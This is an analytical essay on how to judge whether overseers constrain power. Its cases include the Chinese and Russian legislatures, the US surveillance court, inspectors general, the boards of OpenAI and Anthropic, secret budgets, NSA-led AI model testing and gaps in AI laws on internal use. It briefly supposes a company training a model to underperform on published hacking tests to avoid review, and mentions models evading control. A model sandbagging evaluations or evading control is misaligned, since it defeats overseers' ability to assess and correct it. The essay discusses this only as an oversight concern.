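China's National People's Congress has never rejected a bill in full session, though few legislatures have more formal power. The constitution calls it the highest organ of state power and allows it to amend the constitution and dismiss the president. But its nearly 3,000 deputies meet in full for only a week or two each year, and lower congresses elect them from lists that the Communist Party controls. In March 2018, the deputies voted 2,958 to 2, with three abstentions, to abolish the two-term limit on the presidency.

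Deputies also have something to lose. Rory Truex found in *The Returns to Office in a "Rubber Stamp" Parliament* (2014) that a seat for a company's chief executive raised its shareholders' annual returns by 1.5 percentage points.

A lopsided vote can follow serious disagreement. China's property law went through seven readings between 2002 and 2007, partly because critics thought it betrayed socialism, and then about 97% of deputies voted for it. Truex's *Authoritarian Gridlock?* (2020) examined lawmaking under Hu Jintao, who led China from 2002 to 2012, and found that 48% of laws missed the period set for them in the official legislative plan. About 12% took more than ten years to pass.

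When a parliament amends a government bill, the bargaining may be within the executive. Ben Noble (2020), in *Authoritarian Amendments*, traced many of the amendments to government bills in Russia's lower house, the Duma, to disputes between parts of the executive. An official who had lost an argument inside the government could reopen it in parliament by getting a friendly deputy to propose a change.

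A legislature can be a place where powerful people restrain each other without being much of a check itself. That restraint matters when measuring concentrated power, because a ruler whose ministries can delay his bills for years does not control everything. An observer can learn more from how long a bill took and how much it changed than from the final vote.

She should also look at the subject of the bill. Ministries may fight for years over food safety or property yet have no say in how long the president stays in office. The Chinese public first saw the proposal to abolish presidential term limits two weeks before the congress approved it. Legislators who openly dissent on such questions can also be punished. When the Duma voted 443 to 1 to annex Crimea in 2014, Ilya Ponomarev cast the only vote against. Two years later his colleagues removed him from his seat, officially for neglecting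 his duties.

### A court that approves almost everything

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court decides whether the government may wiretap or search suspected spies and terrorists inside the country. It does well on appointment, removal and funding. The Chief Justice picks its 11 judges from the federal bench for terms of up to seven years, the president can't dismiss them, and the judiciary pays for the court. It can also refuse an application. Its weakness is access to information, because usually only the government's lawyers appear and the judge depends on what they choose to file.

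From 1979 to 2012 the U.S. Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received nearly 34,000 applications and rejected 11. Critics concluded that it was a rubber stamp. Reggie Walton, then its presiding judge, replied in letters to the Senate in 2013 that the figures covered only final applications and left out those the government had withdrawn, or never formally submitted, after hearing the court's objections. The court kept its own count for three months that year and found that 24.4% of applications had changed substantively because of its questions or actions.

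The approval rate is a poor test of whether a court is a real overseer. Suppose officials draft 100 requests, 20 of them weak. If the court is strict, they drop ten of the weak requests and find better evidence for the other ten, and the court approves all 90. If the court is captured, they submit all 100 as drafted, and the court approves them. Both courts have an approval rate of 100%, but the captured one has approved 20 requests that the strict one would have refused.

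A 2015 law made the court publish fuller statistics, which also count proposed applications that never became final. In 2017 it considered 1,614 applications. It granted 1,147 as proposed, modified 391, denied 50 in part and denied 26 in full. The government therefore got at least some of what it asked for on 98% of applications, but did not get exactly what it asked for on 29%.

These figures make complete capture unlikely, but they don't prove that the court works well, because some modifications may be trivial. If the public began to judge the court by how often it modified applications, officials could also ask for more than they needed and let the judges cut the excess, which would be another Goodhart effect.

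A more serious problem is that a judge can't correct an error if nobody has shown her the facts. In December 2019 Michael Horowitz, the Justice Department's inspector general, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four. Horowitz's staff then checked 25 other applications against the FBI's supporting files and found apparent errors or poorly supported facts in every one, although the department later concluded that very few of these problems were material.

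Someone with no power to approve or refuse a wiretap thus provided the better evidence about the court, because he could read the files behind the applications.

### Watchdogs the president can dismiss

Inspectors general are the internal watchdogs of American government departments. They have a legal right to their department's records and report to Congress as well as to the department's head, but they can't halt a programme. The president appoints those at the largest departments with the Senate's consent and can remove them. Since 2022 the law has required him to give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, with detailed reasons specific to the case.

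On 24 January 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, with no notice and no explanation beyond "changing priorities". Horowitz kept his post. Eight of those dismissed sued. The administration argued that the constitution lets the president remove executive officials as he likes, so Congress could not make him wait. Ronald Reagan had set some precedent by dismissing all the inspectors general on taking office in 1981, though he later rehired a few, and Congress had not yet passed the notice rule.

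In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, held that Trump had plainly broken the law when he dismissed the eight inspectors general. She still refused to reinstate them while the case continued, partly because he could then have given notice and lawfully dismissed them again 30 days later. The rule therefore did little more than require the president to wait and give reasons before a dismissal, and Trump did neither without having to take anyone back.

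The White House could also apply pressure through funding. In October 2025 its budget office withheld funds from the council that the inspectors general share, and the website where they publish their reports went offline for a time.

Making overseers impossible to dismiss protects the influence of whoever appointed them, so it doesn't guarantee real oversight. A ruler who has chosen every member of a commission will gladly give them long terms. After Viktor Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in 2010, it created a media regulator whose members served nine-year terms, and filled every seat with its own nominees. A later government would have had to keep those members until their terms ended.

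The legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele calls such a system a "Frankenstate" in *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013). Orbán's government could defend many of its new rules by pointing to a similar rule in a respectable democracy. Scheppele replies that a rule that is harmless in one country may be dangerous when combined with others. For example, a generous bonus of seats for the winning party does less damage where an independent court can strike down the winner's laws. She concludes that checklists fail because they examine each rule separately.

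Ozan Varol's *Stealth Authoritarianism* (2015) describes how authoritarian rulers use ordinary law. They sue critics for libel, investigate opponents' taxes, and get constitutional courts to strike down challenges to their power. Foreign governments find it hard to object because democracies also have libel suits and tax inspectors.

If every borrowed rule can be sinister in combination with others, a critic can unfairly condemn any government she dislikes. The five tests help prevent this if she applies them to all of a country's overseers together. One regulator with loyal members may be ordinary patronage, but it is much harder to find an innocent explanation when the same party chose the regulator, the chief prosecutor and most of the constitutional judges.

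### OpenAI's board after 2023

In 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, passed most of these tests. It belonged to a non-profit that controlled the business, it chose its own members, and investors could not remove them. On 17 November it fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Over 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless he came back. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

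A later outside review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over AI safety, so the episode is weak evidence about what happens when a board tries to stop a dangerous model. The oversight was real, since the directors did act, but although they could dismiss one man, they could not keep the staff and money the company needed to survive. They also explained themselves badly, and might have kept more support if they had given better reasons.

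In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company and can appoint and remove every director. OpenAI argues that an ordinary share structure makes it easier to raise the enormous sums AI requires, while the foundation stays in control and gets richer as the business grows.

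The foundation's Safety and Security Committee also gained explicit power to halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. This power is set out in a memorandum with California's attorney general, so OpenAI would find it harder to drop than an internal policy.

The committee's independence is less certain. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has tried to limit the problem. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Altman or someone he designates still makes the routine decision about whether a model is safe enough to release, so the committee has to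 step in to overrule it.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, splits control between two groups. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. The seven co-founders hold, through their company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

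Public shareholders get the other 49.9%. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that they generally can't affect any vote "regardless of how they vote". If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the public vote, and it disappears once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. Similar founder control is common in the industry. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares.

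Anthropic argues that people with no money at stake should choose most of its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the trust, traces it to the founders' belief that AI may soon become immensely powerful. The founders' supervoting power, by contrast, would help insulate them from pressure by outside shareholders, according to two people cited in The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Such pressure could push a company to release a model too early, but insulating the founders from it also removes one of the few outside checks on them.

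| Test | OpenAI's safety committee | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | It belongs to the foundation, many of whose directors also sit on the company's board | Founders helped choose the first trustees, who now elect new ones |
| What can it stop? | Any model release | A release in one special case; otherwise it acts through the directors it elects |
| What money is at stake? | The foundation owns 26% of the company | Trustees have no financial interest in the company |

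Accounts differ on how far the trust can restrain management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) says it can stop company decisions, while Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that, according to the filing, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The company's safety policy explains part of the difference. As Sharma (2026) describes it in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, the chief executive and another senior officer normally decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. Their decision needs approval from both the trust and the board only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its systems add little to the risks other developers already create.

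In other cases the trustees would have to persuade the directors to overrule the chief executive, or replace them with directors who would. That could take much longer than a product launch. The trust's majority is also thin, because the board has seven seats and the trust needs all four of its own to outvote the rest. Sharma notes that one seat requires additional approval. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by a writer using the name loops, reports that in early October 2026 one of the four seats was empty and the chief executive could break a tie.

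Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust is strongest when the founders are divided or the staff side against them, and weakest in a crisis like OpenAI's, when management and employees were united. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The four trustees in October were a health-charity executive, a national security expert, a former head of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. That fits the description, but people from outside the field may be harder for the company to influence.

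Outsiders could not examine much of this until the company sold shares. The trust agreement was still private in early October, and Anthropic later published it with its filing. The agreement lets outside shareholders enforce its terms only if they have held at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. Very few could meet those conditions. The trustees, the company and the founders have their own enforcement rights.

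Another form of the funding test is whether the company can afford a pause. Sharma suggests that boards work out what a 90-day delay would cost before they approve a launch. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has $131 billion on hand and has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing. It could easily survive a short delay, but it needs years of rising revenue to meet those commitments, and directors will know this when they vote.

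If either company's overseers never block a release, outsiders won't know whether managers dropped every plan they expected the overseers to reject or the overseers simply objected to nothing. The surveillance court presents the same problem. Sharma proposes that companies record who overrode a pause, and why, before the release goes ahead. If they also published how many releases their overseers had delayed or changed, outsiders would have a figure similar to the court's count of modified applications.

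## How do secret programmes and budgets escape their overseers?

Overseers can't check a programme that nobody has told them about, even if they have secure jobs and the power to stop it. Most democracies therefore have rules that let a few trusted outsiders see secret work. Officials can often avoid scrutiny without breaking these rules, because the rules let them limit how many people they tell and how much they say.

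### Levels, compartments and small briefings

American officials classify information at three levels, according to the harm they expect if it gets out. Confidential information could damage national security, secret information could damage it seriously, and top secret information could do "exceptionally grave damage". The agency that produced the information usually chooses the level. The rules forbid officials to classify a document just because it is embarrassing, but an outsider who hasn't seen the document can rarely prove that they broke this rule.

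Even with the right level of security clearance, a person can see the most sensitive work only if she is also admitted to a *compartment*, a closed group of people who may know about a particular programme. Suppose a department has ten compartments and admits an auditor to nine. She may not know that the tenth exists. The department can charge all its overruns to the tenth, and the nine she checks will appear within budget.

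Secrecy rules also limit which legislators learn about a programme. American presidents normally have to inform the intelligence committees of both houses of Congress about covert operations. In extraordinary circumstances they may tell only the "Gang of Eight", who are the party leaders in each house and the senior member from each party on the two committees. Those eight usually hear about the operation in person and are not allowed to discuss it with their staff or colleagues. Similarly, the Pentagon needs to report its "waived" programmes only to the senior members of the defence committees.

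The president can't dismiss these legislators, and they can vote against the money. But to win the vote, they would have to tell a majority of their colleagues what the money is for. They also have to judge alone whether a programme is legal and whether it works.

Governments often list secret spending under another heading. The US constitution requires a published account of all public spending, but a 1949 law lets the CIA receive money that Congress voted to other departments. Much of the agency's budget has traditionally been included in the Pentagon's. When a taxpayer sued to see the CIA's accounts, the Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that he had no standing to bring the case. Since 2007 the law has required the government to publish the total budget for national intelligence, but not each agency's share.

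### How five secret programmes came out

The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, and for most of the war almost no one in Congress who voted for the money knew what it was for. The army drew the money from broad budget headings such as "Expediting Production". In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator leading an inquiry into wasteful war spending, asked about a huge plant at Hanford in Washington state. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, asked him to leave it alone, and Truman did. In 1944 Stimson and his colleagues told seven congressional leaders about the bomb, and the leaders got the funding approved without awkward questions. Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945, and the public learned of the project that August, when he announced the bombing of Hiroshima.

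The case for keeping the Manhattan Project secret was unusually strong, since a debate in Congress could have alerted Germany. But Soviet spies reported on the project for years, so the secrecy hid it more effectively from Congress than from the Soviet government.

The American government did not admit until 1992 that the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs its spy satellites, existed. In August 1994 senators on the intelligence committee revealed that the agency was building a headquarters near Washington for over $300 million, on a site that appeared to be a defence contractor's offices. The committee had approved budgets that contained the money, but complained that the agency had never presented the project as a separate item with its full cost. A review by the CIA and the Pentagon found that the agency had broken budgeting guidelines but had not intended to mislead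 Congress.

It then emerged that the agency had also built up about $4 billion in unspent funds. Officials told the New York Times in 1996 that the agency had lost track of much of this money, largely because of its internal secrecy. Its managers, like Mao's government with its grain figures, didn't know the true number either. The agency's director and his deputy lost their jobs.

Burglars, rather than the bureau's overseers, exposed the FBI's secret campaign against domestic political groups. The campaign, called COINTELPRO, ran from 1956 to 1971. The bureau infiltrated the groups, tried to discredit their leaders, and sent Martin Luther King an anonymous letter that he took as urging him to kill himself. In 1971 activists broke into an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed its files to newspapers. One sheet carried the word COINTELPRO without explanation, and a television reporter,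 Carl Stern, sued and obtained the first documents about it in 1973. In December 1974 a newspaper reported that the CIA had also spied domestically, and the Senate set up an investigating committee under Frank Church.

The Church Committee found that telegraph companies had been giving the government copies of international telegrams since 1945. By the end of the programme, analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, were selecting about 150,000 messages a month. Congress could have asked about such programmes much earlier. In 1956 Senator Leverett Saltonstall said the CIA was willing to talk, but legislators like himself were reluctant to seek information they would rather not have. After the committee's work, Congress created the permanent intelligence committees and the surveillance court.

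In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the NSA, without that court's approval, to intercept certain international calls and emails and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. The administration told the court's presiding judge but not the other judges, and at first briefed only the four senior members of the intelligence committees. For the first year and a half, only one lawyer in the Justice Department office that writes legal opinions knew about the programme, and his successors found serious flaws in his reasoning.

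Senator Jay Rockefeller learned of the NSA's secret interception programme in 2003. In a handwritten letter to the vice president, he said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate it without consulting staff or counsel. He put a sealed copy in the committee's safe. The New York Times revealed the interceptions in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year. The government did not confirm the bulk collection of phone records until 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked a court order. Three months earlier, Senator Ron Wyden had publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected any data on millions of Americans. The director said no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was false but could not correct it without breaking the Senate's secrecy rules.

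The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons from other governments. It joined the 1972 treaty that banned them and then expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed medicines and vaccines. The treaty did not provide for inspections. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found this plausible. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. Meselson's team then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that nearly all had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

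Senate committees helped expose the satellite agency's headquarters and the collection of telegrams. In the other cases, burglars, journalists, a defector or the government itself made the first disclosure. All of these programmes became public, so we can't tell from them how often secrecy succeeds.

### Finding Russia's secret spending by subtraction

An outsider can sometimes measure a secret budget without a leak. If a government publishes its total spending and the parts that are not secret, the difference is the secret part. Russia has not published detailed federal spending since 2022, but the Gaidar Institute, a research institute in Moscow, pieced together the open part for 2025 from scattered sources. As The Moscow Times reports in *War Spending Pushes Russia’s Classified Budget Outlays to Post-Soviet High*, the calculation in trillions of roubles was

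42.9 − 30.6 = 12.3

which makes about 28.6% of federal spending secret. The share was 24.9% in 2024 and 15.1% in 2021, the last full year before the invasion of Ukraine.

The institute thinks that military spending was the main reason for the increase. It also found that the government had moved some spending from open to secret lines, particularly social spending. Open social spending fell from 8.4 trillion roubles to 6.5 trillion. If the government simply reclassified all of that 1.9 trillion, the secret share would otherwise have been

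(12.3 − 1.9) / 42.9 ≈ 24%

which is slightly below the 2024 figure. That is an extreme assumption, because part of the fall may have been a real cut. But it means that a rising secret share does not by itself prove that a government is doing more in secret. It may be hiding things it used to do openly, and a pensioner can't tell from the budget whether the government has cut a benefit or only hidden it.

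Other estimates are higher. Mironenko (2024), in *Secret spending hits record level*, calculated that 31.6% of the draft 2025 budget the government sent to parliament was secret. Kluge (2026), in *Russian military spending surges by 30% in early 2026*, found that the secret share was even larger in the first three months of 2026.

| Estimate | Secret spending (trillion roubles) | Total (trillion roubles) | Secret share |
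|---|---|---|---|
| Draft budget for 2025 (Mironenko) | about 13.1 | 41.5 | 31.6% |
| Spending in 2025 (Gaidar Institute) | 12.3 | 42.9 | 28.6% |
| Spending in January–March 2026 (Kluge) | 4.9 | 12.8 | 38.2% |

These figures do not contradict each other. The first is a plan, and the second is an estimate of what the government spent. The third covers a single quarter, and Russia tends to pay for arms contracts early in the year.

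Estimating secret spending by subtraction is also sensitive to small errors in the figure for open spending. A draft law on the 2025 budget listed open spending of 31.6 trillion roubles, one trillion more than the Gaidar Institute counted. With that figure, secret spending would be 11.3 trillion, or 26.3% of the total.

The government can also change the secret share by moving payments from one year to the next. Kluge suspects that it did this to keep the 2025 deficit within its target. The deficit came in exactly as planned even though spending had been running ahead, and secret spending was surprisingly low late in the year. If the finance ministry delayed 0.5 trillion roubles of secret payments from December to January, the secret share without the delay would have been 29.5% for 2025 and 35.8% for the first quarter of 2026, and the jump between them would have been much smaller.

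Secret spending and military spending only partly overlap. *A Budget for a Fifth Year of War* (Cooper, 2026) puts Russia's military spending in 2025 at about 16 trillion roubles, which is more than the whole secret budget, so a good part of it must be in open budget lines. Kluge estimates that about 85% of secret spending goes to the military. That leaves roughly 0.7 trillion roubles for other purposes in the first quarter of 2026, and subtraction can't show what those purposes were.

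Publishing a number doesn't guarantee that people will hear about it. Mironenko reports that the finance ministry's press release on the draft 2025 budget gave detailed figures for every category except the largest, defence, which got one paragraph with no numbers. The previous year, the newspaper Kommersant had reported the record military budget and then removed the article after a call from the prime minister's press secretary. The Russian government could also make the subtraction impossible by no longer publishing the total.

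### Opaque systems inside secret agencies

Subtraction measures only spending, which reveals little about what an AI system does. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that two kinds of opacity make each other worse. Secrecy stops outsiders from seeing how an agency makes its decisions. If the agency relies on an AI system whose reasoning nobody can follow, its own officials can't fully explain those decisions either.

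The usual remedy for secrecy is to give someone, such as an inspector general, access to the programme and let her question the people responsible. If she asks why the air force bombed a house, an analyst who chose the target himself can tell her what he saw and why he thought it was a weapons store, and she can check his account against the pictures. If a model flagged the house, the analyst may be able to say only that it got a high score. *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book on the subject, describes further obstacles. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data that a contractor used to train a model. Legislators may not learn that an AI system had any part in an intelligence report or a failed strike, so they don't know which incidents to investigate.

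People can't fully explain their own judgements either, and an analyst may lie to protect himself. An investigator can rerun a stored model on the same pictures, or change one detail to see whether the score changes, which she can't do with an analyst's memory. But she can do this only if the agency keeps the model and its records and gives her access to both.

Basic facts about military AI in the United States are hard to find. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inventories of its AI systems are secret and that its intelligence agencies may classify some or all of their AI spending. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

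The Pentagon has also been planning to let companies train models on classified data. At present, an agency can run a commercial model on a secret network, and outsiders can test the public version. Once a company has trained a version on secret reports, tests of the public version no longer show how the agency's model behaves, and nobody without a clearance can test the agency's model. Such a model might also reveal secrets from one compartment to a user who belongs to another, which gives the agency a good reason to restrict access further.

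### Who tests the most capable models?

In 2026 American officials fought over whether a civilian office or the intelligence agencies should test new AI models. The civilian office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested models before their release and published some of its findings. The fight became urgent when Anthropic's Mythos model turned out to be very good at hacking. In May, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026), Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an evaluation centre inside the intelligence community. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought the NSA needed early access to such models but wanted the Commerce Department involved too.

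President Trump largely settled the matter on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may voluntarily give the government access to these for up to 30 days before other partners get them. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role. A week later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

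The government finished the detailed rules for this testing in August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it would show them only to participating companies. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies those were. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued for the rules in September and quickly received 132 pages. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), these pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

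So CAISI did not become part of an intelligence agency, but the intelligence side prevailed on most of the important points. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It still does some public work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced later that month that the centre was seeking comments on draft guidance for measuring how much AI improves what people can do. Outsiders can therefore still see and criticise some of its methods, but they can no longer see what it finds when it tests a model.

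The two sides also disagree about how much power the government has gained. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) says that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products. The order rules out a mandatory licence. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the administration separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking skills. A company that has seen this may not feel free to refuse a voluntary test. Without the rules and the list of participants, outsiders can't tell how much choice companies have.

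The old arrangement was not very open either. The Congressional Research Service notes that CAISI's parent agency had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that did not provide for public transparency and left out other leading developers.

### What needs to stay secret, and who could check it

There is a good case for keeping some of this testing secret. A detailed report on a model's hacking skills could tell criminals which model to use and what to ask it for. Secret test questions also reduce the Goodhart effect. A company that wants to avoid review could train its model to fail a published set of hacking tasks, but it can't easily do that with tasks it has never seen.

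These arguments justify hiding the questions and the most dangerous results, but not who takes part or what rules they follow. Exam boards keep their questions secret until exam day and still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the results. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, took a similar position in a June letter, which welcomed the NSA's role but asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

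Another problem is that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes giving the assessment to government-funded research centres that already have staff with security clearances, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres take no money from AI companies, so they would have no stake in whether a model counts as covered. But the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, sponsors many of them, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency they would be checking.

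Deeks would rely more on Congress. She proposes a law on high-risk AI in national security, modelled on the rules for covert action, and a joint committee with permanent expert staff. The staff would help with the problem Rockefeller had if they could attend the briefings. Patel doubts that the covert action model fits, because it assumes separate operations that a president can report one by one, while an AI system that helps run a battlefield may be working all the time. Congress would first have to decide which of the system's many outputs it wants reported.

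Deeks also hopes that technology companies and foreign allies will restrain agencies that need their help. Patel finds this unlikely for companies, since they want the contracts and often keep their own data secret. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose, and the public learned about a dispute that might otherwise have stayed private. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which may discourage others from refusing.

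Patel's proposals include unclassified summaries of the secret AI inventories, and laws that set minimum staffing for agencies' internal watchdogs and let them report directly to Congress. She points out that the surveillance court has published redacted versions of important opinions since Congress required a review of which ones the government could declassify. These opinions describe programmes that the government had long kept secret, which suggests that it could publish more about its AI systems than it usually admits. The agencies would still choose what to black out, so an outsider would need to compare the summaries with the full inventories.

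## Which AI capabilities can a company leave out of its reports?

An AI company can't classify its work as the NSA can, but it may not need to, because laws on advanced AI require reports only under certain conditions. The company can lawfully withhold everything else. Legislators have mainly used four conditions: releasing a model to outsiders, training it with more than a set amount of computation, earning more than a set revenue, and using the model inside the company.

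### What each law counts

The computation trigger needs some explaining. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and this takes a vast number of additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about

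6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations used in training. A developer can calculate a model's total before training begins, so it knows in advance whether the laws will apply.

The California law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires anyone who trains such a model to publish a basic report when releasing it and to tell the state about serious incidents. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and report on internal use. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, so a large company can't avoid these duties by moving its research into a subsidiary.

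The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and no revenue test. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A voluntary code of practice sets out how companies that sign it can comply.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
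| Revenue threshold for the fuller duties | None | $500 million | $500 million |
| Report on internal use | Depends on how one reads the Act | Confidential summary, normally every three months | Confidential summary, normally every three months |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Status | Rules for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Signed September 2025 | Amended March 2026, takes effect January 2027 |

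New York amended its law before it took effect. Governor Kathy Hochul thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", so she signed it in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended version copies much of California's law, including its definition of catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, lists similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, so anything California's text leaves out may go unreported in other states too.

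Congress may override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a House draft in June that would do so, and Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reported on a Senate draft that would too. Both were still proposals in September. The changes the European Commission proposed in November 2025 mainly delayed rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which are separate from the rules for general-purpose models.

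### One research model under three laws

Suppose a company has revenue of $2 billion and offices in San Francisco, New York and Paris. It trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and never releases it. Engineers in all three offices use the model to design experiments and write most of the code for its successor.

Under California law, a company that uses a model only internally has not "deployed" it, because deployment means making a model available to a third party. The company therefore does not have to publish a report on the model. Its published framework must still describe how it handles risks from internal use, and it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of those risks. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another "reasonable schedule."

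The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly stricter. The regulator has to agree to any other schedule, and the company must file a statement with its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, though not a list of its models. But the act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. If the San Francisco office alone worked on the model, the company would not have to tell New York about it.

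European law is less clear. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, think the Act probably covers the Paris office, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service "for own use". The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but a system used to speed up the development of a commercial product should not qualify. Kwon and Casper conclude that regulators would mainly receive a high-level description of the company's safety procedures, because the code requires detailed reports only for models placed on the market. But they also cite a passage in the Act's preamble that treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a working system. If that passage applies, it seems the company must also file the detailed report. These boundaries were untested when they wrote.

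If the company's revenue were only $300 million, the two American states would require incident reports but no summary of internal use. The same would be true of a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars from investors but had nothing to sell.

Even a large company could leave out of its summary what someone watching for concentrated power most wants to know. California defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with certain weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. If the research model helped the company's owners profile their critics or outmanoeuvre regulators, the company would not have to mention this in the summary. The legislature wrote the law to prevent disasters, and a summary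 that reports no catastrophic risks is little evidence about who is gaining power.

### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

Kwon and Casper compared the three laws and a proposed federal one, and found that each could miss internal deployment in three ways.

The first gap concerns internal use. California and New York require large developers to review a model's risks before releasing it or using it "extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. Internal use is also hard to separate from development, because a model can do useful work while it is still being developed. A strict definition would burden ordinary experiments, while a loose one would let a company describe almost anything as research.

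The second gap concerns systems that keep changing after somebody has assessed them. Public products have versions, partly because customers dislike surprises, but engineers can alter an internal model every day. The laws largely let the company decide which changes are big enough to report. Suppose its rule is to report any change that improves performance by more than 5%, and its engineers make a 4% improvement every week for 12 weeks. The total improvement is

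1.04¹² − 1 ≈ 60%

and no single step required a report. A quarterly summary would still arrive, but the state laws don't require the underlying test results.

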